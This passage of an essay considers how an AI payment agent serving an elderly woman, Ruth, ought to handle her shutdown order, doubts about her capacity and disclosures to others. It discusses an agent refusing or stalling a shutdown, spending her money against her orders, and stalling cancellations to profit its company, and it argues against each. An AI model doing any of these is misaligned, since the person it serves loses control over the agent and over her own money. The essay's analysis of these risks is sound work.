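#### An order to shut the agent off

One evening Ruth writes, "Turn yourself off. I don't want you any more." The agent should tell her once which payments will stop, offer to move her regular bills to automatic payments through her bank, and shut down that evening. It should not keep asking her to reconsider.

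One argument for obeying Ruth's order to shut off is that she should keep control over the software. If the agent could ignore the order whenever it judged her to be confused, her off switch would work only when the agent agreed with her, and she would have no way to correct a wrong judgment. This argument is stronger than the usual one, that stopping takes less understanding than starting. The usual argument gives only weak support here because shutting the agent off also removes a protection.

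Both developers' documents support human control over AI systems, in slightly different ways. According to KIberblick, OpenAI does not want its models to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to undermine properly authorized people who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop, but they add that this does not mean doing whatever an individual user says. A company could read that as allowing it to keep Ruth's agent running, but this would be a poor reading for a product she bought to act on her behalf.

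Ruth could still lose her heating if the agent obeys the instruction to shut down. Her essential bills should therefore be set up so that they don't depend on the agent. The gas company, for example, can collect its payment through her bank. The agent can check those payments for mistakes while it is running, and they will continue if it stops. The company that provides the agent should also send Ruth a list of the bills due in the next month, with a copy to her friend if Ruth agreed to that in advance. If Dennis suggested the shutdown, the copy may help her friend discover that.

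The agent should obey when Ruth turns it off, even if she has lost capacity. Her daughter can restart it under the power of attorney. If Ruth then turns it off every night because its messages frighten her, her daughter should remove it from Ruth's phone and use it from her own phone.

### Can an agent be trusted to judge its principal?

An agent that judges its principal's capacity gains a reason to disobey her. Nearly any unwelcome order could count as a sign of confusion. If Ruth asked the agent to cancel her subscription or move her savings to a rival company, the business behind the agent would profit from the agent deciding that she did not understand what she was doing. A company might cause this unintentionally by tuning its agent to keep customers.

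The best reply is to limit what the agent may do when it doubts a person's capacity. It may explain again, delay briefly or refer the matter to a human. Doubt should never justify a new payment, a longer contract, a refusal to shut down or a finding that capacity is lost. An outside auditor could compare how often the agent delays orders that cost its company money with how often it delays other orders of the same size. If canceling the subscription took seven days and renewing it took one tap, concern for Ruth would probably not explain the difference.

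Insurance premiums can be a hard case for this limit. Suppose Ruth tells the agent to stop paying for her long-term care insurance, cannot say what the policy is for, and the premium is due tomorrow. Paying would spend her money against her order, so the agent should do it only if she agreed at 72 to a grace period for such policies. Otherwise it should stop paying, and the company should immediately alert her friend and anyone with authority over her money. She could lose the policy, but if the agent could spend against her order whenever it thought the cause was good enough, there would be no clear limit on what it could do with her money.

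Some people would go further and forbid the agent from judging its principal's capacity at all. It would follow her instructions, apply the limits she chose while well, and leave decisions about capacity to doctors and courts. This approach is attractive because it is predictable, respects the presumption of capacity, and gives the company no opening to claim falsely that she is confused.

But such an agent is easy to use against its principal. If Dennis learns the limits and has Ruth repeat his request after every waiting period, an agent that never considers whether she understands will send him her savings. If Ruth believed she was buying a house, a human representative who sent the money would be careless at best.

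A workable middle position is for the agent to judge only whether Ruth understands a particular payment, without estimating whether she has dementia or has capacity in general. The agent already makes a similar judgment when it decides whether an instruction is clear enough to follow. Ruth can settle the question herself by answering when the agent asks about the payment. However, an agent that has recorded thirty failures to understand has in effect built up an assessment of her, whatever the company calls it. Limiting how long these records affect later decisions would help, but it would also hide a steady decline. How to balance those two harms is still unclear.

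### When the agent may tell other people

Ruth may have told her agent about debts, a romance or a fear of losing her memory because she did not want her daughter to know. An agent that passes this on betrays her trust, even if it is trying to help. She may then stop using it, or stop telling it the truth.

*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's new guidance in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The user has mentioned a pregnancy in another conversation, and ChatGPT should leave it out of the message. By the same reasoning, an agent that emails a roofer for Ruth should not mention that she gets confused.

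Telling someone about a concern is different, because the disclosure is then the purpose of the message. Four conditions would keep it within what Ruth accepted:

- She named the person and the kind of concern while she had capacity.
- The agent tells her that it is sending the message, and shows it to her.
- The message contains only enough for the person to help.
- The person is not the one whose conduct caused the concern.

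The message might read, "Ruth asked us to contact you if she seemed to need help with a large payment. Please call her." It does not mention Dennis, the amount or dementia. If Ruth wants her friend to know more, she can explain on the phone.

As her mother's legal representative, Ruth's daughter may be entitled to the payment records, but not automatically to Ruth's conversations with the agent.

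If Ruth named nobody, the agent should ask her whom she would like to tell. If she answers "nobody", the agent should normally respect that, even while her capacity is in doubt. But in an emergency, such as when Ruth writes that she has fallen and cannot get up, the agent should call for help. Strong evidence that someone is emptying her accounts may justify a report to adult protective services. The company should have a trained person decide whether to report, within the privacy and reporting laws where she lives.

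Disclosure can also help an exploiter. If Ruth's daughter is stealing from her and hears from the company that Ruth seems confused, she learns that Ruth is less likely to notice. Using a contact who is not Ruth's representative reduces this risk, and the company should send nothing to anyone who stands to gain from the payment in question. But the company cannot always tell who is behind a suspicious payment, since a son, for example, may have Dennis's bank details.

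Even telling Ruth first is risky, because Dennis may be reading her messages or sitting beside her. The company could send the message to her friend at the same moment it tells Ruth, so that Dennis has no time to talk her out of it. Hiding the message from her would be safer in a few cases, but it would always make the agent an informer.

None of this helps Ruth if she named only her daughter and her daughter is the thief. The agent then has no honest relative to call and no reliable way to discover that the daughter is stealing.
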